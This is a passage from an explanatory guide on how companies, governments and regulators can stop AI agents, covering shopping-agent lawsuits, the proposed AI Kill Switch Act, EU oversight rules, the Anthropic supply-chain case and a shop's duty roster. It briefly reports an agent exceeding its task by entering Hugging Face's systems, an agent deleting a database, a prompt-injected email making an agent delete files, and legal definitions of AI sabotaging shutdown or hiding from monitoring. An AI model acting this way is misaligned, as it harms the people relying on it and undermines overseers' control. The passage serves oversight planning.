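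A ruling that an agent doesn't break the law doesn't give the agent a right to access. Amazon lost the argument about hacking law but was still able to block a different company's agent less than seven weeks later.

### Security and property, or competition and choice

Amazon argues that a business may decide whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also objects on security grounds, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them.

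The security argument did badly in the Perplexity case. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks, and only one of the examples involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon. The general concern is real, though. In Straiker's 2025 demonstration, a polite email led Comet's agent to delete a user's files. The same attack would have worked as well on somebody who had given the agent access to a shopping account.

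Perplexity responds that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to look at it. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, which gives it a second reason to keep rivals out. The court accepted part of Perplexity's argument and wrote that a ban would "impair consumer choice". *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading.

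Both sides have a point about identification. A tool provider can't slow an agent down, cut it off when it misbehaves or find its owner if it can't tell the agent from a person. The Australian gym could hardly have noticed that a program was cancelling a member's place on the waiting list. But once agents identify themselves, a dominant store can exclude every agent except its own. A sensible rule, which the Perplexity case did not produce, would require agents to identify themselves and large platforms to justify any refusal by what an agent does, regardless of who made it.

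For now, a company should assume that a website's owner can refuse its agent access. If the shop's agent orders spare parts by logging in to a wholesaler's site as an employee, the shop should get the wholesaler's written permission first, or use an interface the wholesaler provides for agents.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the disputes so far, companies used powers they already had. A bill before Congress would require the largest AI companies to maintain such powers and let the federal government order their use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The draft that Lieu's office published, dated ten days earlier, covers a company that meets three conditions:

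- It operates an AI system, or a product that includes one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface.
- With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition could delay coverage of new models. If each model counts as a separate system, the bill wouldn't cover one released in June until January at the earliest, because it earned nothing the year before. The delay disappears if all of a company's models count as one system. The draft doesn't specify which reading applies, though it lets the Department of Homeland Security revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

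A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. It must weigh the risk that a measure disrupts critical infrastructure.

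The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has happened. An incident is covered if the system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides an ability or action from monitoring, pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, or behaves in a way nobody intended and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Only the last requires harm. The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

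| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The department issues its first rules | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| A company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| After an order, the company preserves records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary decides | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
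| The company appeals to the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order |

A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that only just meets the revenue condition would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that, under the bill, the company itself would carry out any government order. Officials would have no direct access to its servers, though they could inspect afterwards. As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

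Supporters argue that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their own systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to help in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to do better.

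Thierer is probably right about speed, because a company that notices a problem can act before three government offices have conferred. The bill would then help more by making companies keep a working shutoff ready. But the draft itself doesn't require them to rehearse using it, so the department's rules would have to.

### What the bill would leave running

Every power in the bill applies to a model or to users' access to it. If the department ordered the provider of the shop's model to shut it down, the agents would stop writing tool calls, but queued refunds would still go out and copied payment tokens would still work. The bill doesn't require anyone to revoke the tokens, and the model provider couldn't revoke them because the payment company issued them.

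If the shop's host program switches to another provider whenever its first choice is unavailable, the agents could carry on with a different model a few seconds later. A developer also can't recall a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. The bill suits dangers that come from the model itself, such as an ability to break into other systems, but it does little about an agent that is dangerous because of its credentials, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

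The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu's office gives as a reason for it. The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agent was taking part in an OpenAI evaluation. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model involved.

One could reasonably argue that the exclusion wouldn't apply, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's live systems are not one. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that the agent was still working on its test when it entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could also dispute that the agent pursued an unintended goal, since according to Thierer the system did what somebody had directed it to do.

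The exclusion exists because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting a shutdown, and a company that faced an emergency order after every such result might test less. Congress could limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment. The department couldn't make this change alone, because each year it can revise the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents.

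### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A system stopped after cancelling a customer's order but before placing the new one would probably not be in a safe state.

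Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An employee who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent doesn't have the authority the Act requires. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

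These duties apply only to high-risk uses, which include hiring and decisions about credit. They most likely don't cover an agent that answers emails and proposes refunds for kettles. They probably would if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that involves judging people's creditworthiness.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties, including the oversight rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed to move that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Under a separate timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

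The EU rules and the American bill would therefore give different parties the power to stop an agent. An employee at the deploying company can act on a single bad decision within seconds, but can't do anything about a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. A government order to the developer affects all of those companies at once, including those whose agents were working properly.

### When someone else can switch the agent off

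Each of these powers is also a risk for a company that depends on an agent. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the American bill has raised worries about business continuity. Under the draft, the shop would receive notice of an order against its model provider only "to the extent practicable", and only the provider could appeal.

The most important dispute about this dependence is between Anthropic and the US military. Anthropic wanted to keep certain limits on how the government used its models and refused the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful use". In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon argued neither the military nor its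 suppliers could rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time".

Anthropic challenged both designations and won against one. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August that the designation was invalid and that the government had used it to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI. The judge called the government's supporting record "slim".

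On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after the military had installed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited times when the model had refused tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those refusals.

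The two courts interpreted different laws. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, which the judge didn't find. The appeals court held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, doesn't require one, so a reasonable fear that the model might fail during an operation was enough. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

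In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute defends the government's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of something the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of it. This concern is reasonable, because a commander can't plan an operation around a tool that may refuse an order halfway through.

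But the court's reasoning reaches much further. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company also becomes a risk if it says it will cut off customers who don't pay. Almost every supplier of hosted software can change or withdraw its product, so a test based on that ability alone hardly distinguishes a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one.

The ruling is also in tension with the Kill Switch Act. The court counted a developer's continuing influence over its model as a reason to exclude the developer from military work, but the bill would fine a large developer that couldn't shut its model down. The draft has no exception for models the government uses. If it becomes law, someone will have to decide whether a developer needs a kill switch for a copy running on a closed military network, and who may use it.

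The designation stood as of late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

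A company can be affected even if it doesn't work on anything military. If the shop won a contract to supply kettles to army bases, it might have to report where it used Claude and stop using it for that contract. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it depends on the case whether this would extend to an agent that handles the shop's ordinary customer email. If it did, the shop would lose its agent because of a dispute between its AI supplier and its military customer.

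The simplest protection is to make sure people can still do the work. At the shop, employees can take over the refunds, so losing the agents would be a nuisance rather than a crisis. A second model provider helps a company with more to lose, but only if the company has already tested that provider's model with its own tools, because resistance to prompt injection varies so much between models. The host program also has to distinguish an outage from a deliberate stop. If an employee stops the agents because they are leaking data, a backup model shouldn't take over.

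### What to settle in contracts

Most suppliers won't change their standard terms for a small shop. The shop can still read those terms before connecting a tool, ask about anything missing, and choose another supplier if the answers are bad.

The main issue with the model provider and the host-program vendor is notice. The shop should find out when they may suspend its account without notice, how much notice they give otherwise, and how to reach a person who can reverse a mistaken suspension. If the host program includes access to a model, the shop should ask whether it could connect its own account with the model provider, as some of Windsurf's customers did.

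The payment company should state in its terms whether an agent may use the service and how the agent must identify itself. The shop also needs to know whom to phone at night, and who bears the loss if a false refund goes out after the shop has asked for access to be cut off. A promise to refuse all API calls within ten minutes of a phone call from a named person is more useful than a promise to "act promptly", because the shop can test it.

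The cloud host should keep the shop's data for a stated period after suspending its account and let the shop retrieve its logs. PocketOS got its deleted data back because its host could recover it, and a company should know before a deletion whether its own host can do the same. The shop should store copies of its logs and supplier contact list with a different company.

Every contract should also let the shop stop an agent at any time without a penalty. If a supplier charges for a minimum number of calls, or the shop has promised its own customers a refund within an hour, the person on duty has a financial reason to delay stopping the agent.

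### A duty roster

A written procedure doesn't help if three people each think that one of the others will start it. The shop should name one person for each duty and a second in case the first doesn't answer. With invented names, its roster might look like this:

| Duty | First | Backup | May do without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | Priya until 16:00, then Tom | Ines | Block one agent or all of them at the gateway |
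| Cut off credentials and call suppliers | Marek | Priya | Revoke tokens, and ask the payment company to refuse calls |
| Handle affected customers | Tom | Ines | Make urgent refunds by hand and send corrections |
| Preserve the evidence | Marek | Jonas | Copy logs and queues, and refuse to delete anything |
| Restart the agents | Ines | Jonas | Allow lookups and drafts, with refunds only after Marek agrees |

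Stopping the agents should be easier than restarting them. Priya needs only a suspicion to block them, and the shop shouldn't blame her if she turns out to be wrong, because an hour of manual refunds does little harm. Ines has to know what went wrong before she lets the agents pay out money again, and Marek has to confirm that the old tokens no longer work.

Each person needs a login that works when they need to cut off access. If the identity provider is down or has locked the shop out, Priya can't reach the gateway with her usual account, so the shop should keep an emergency account that doesn't depend on that provider, with an alert whenever anyone uses it. The payment company also needs an up-to-date list of these people, since it may refuse to act for a caller it can't verify.

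The roster has to cover every hour when an agent can act. If nobody is on call overnight, the gateway should stop accepting refund requests when the last employee leaves.
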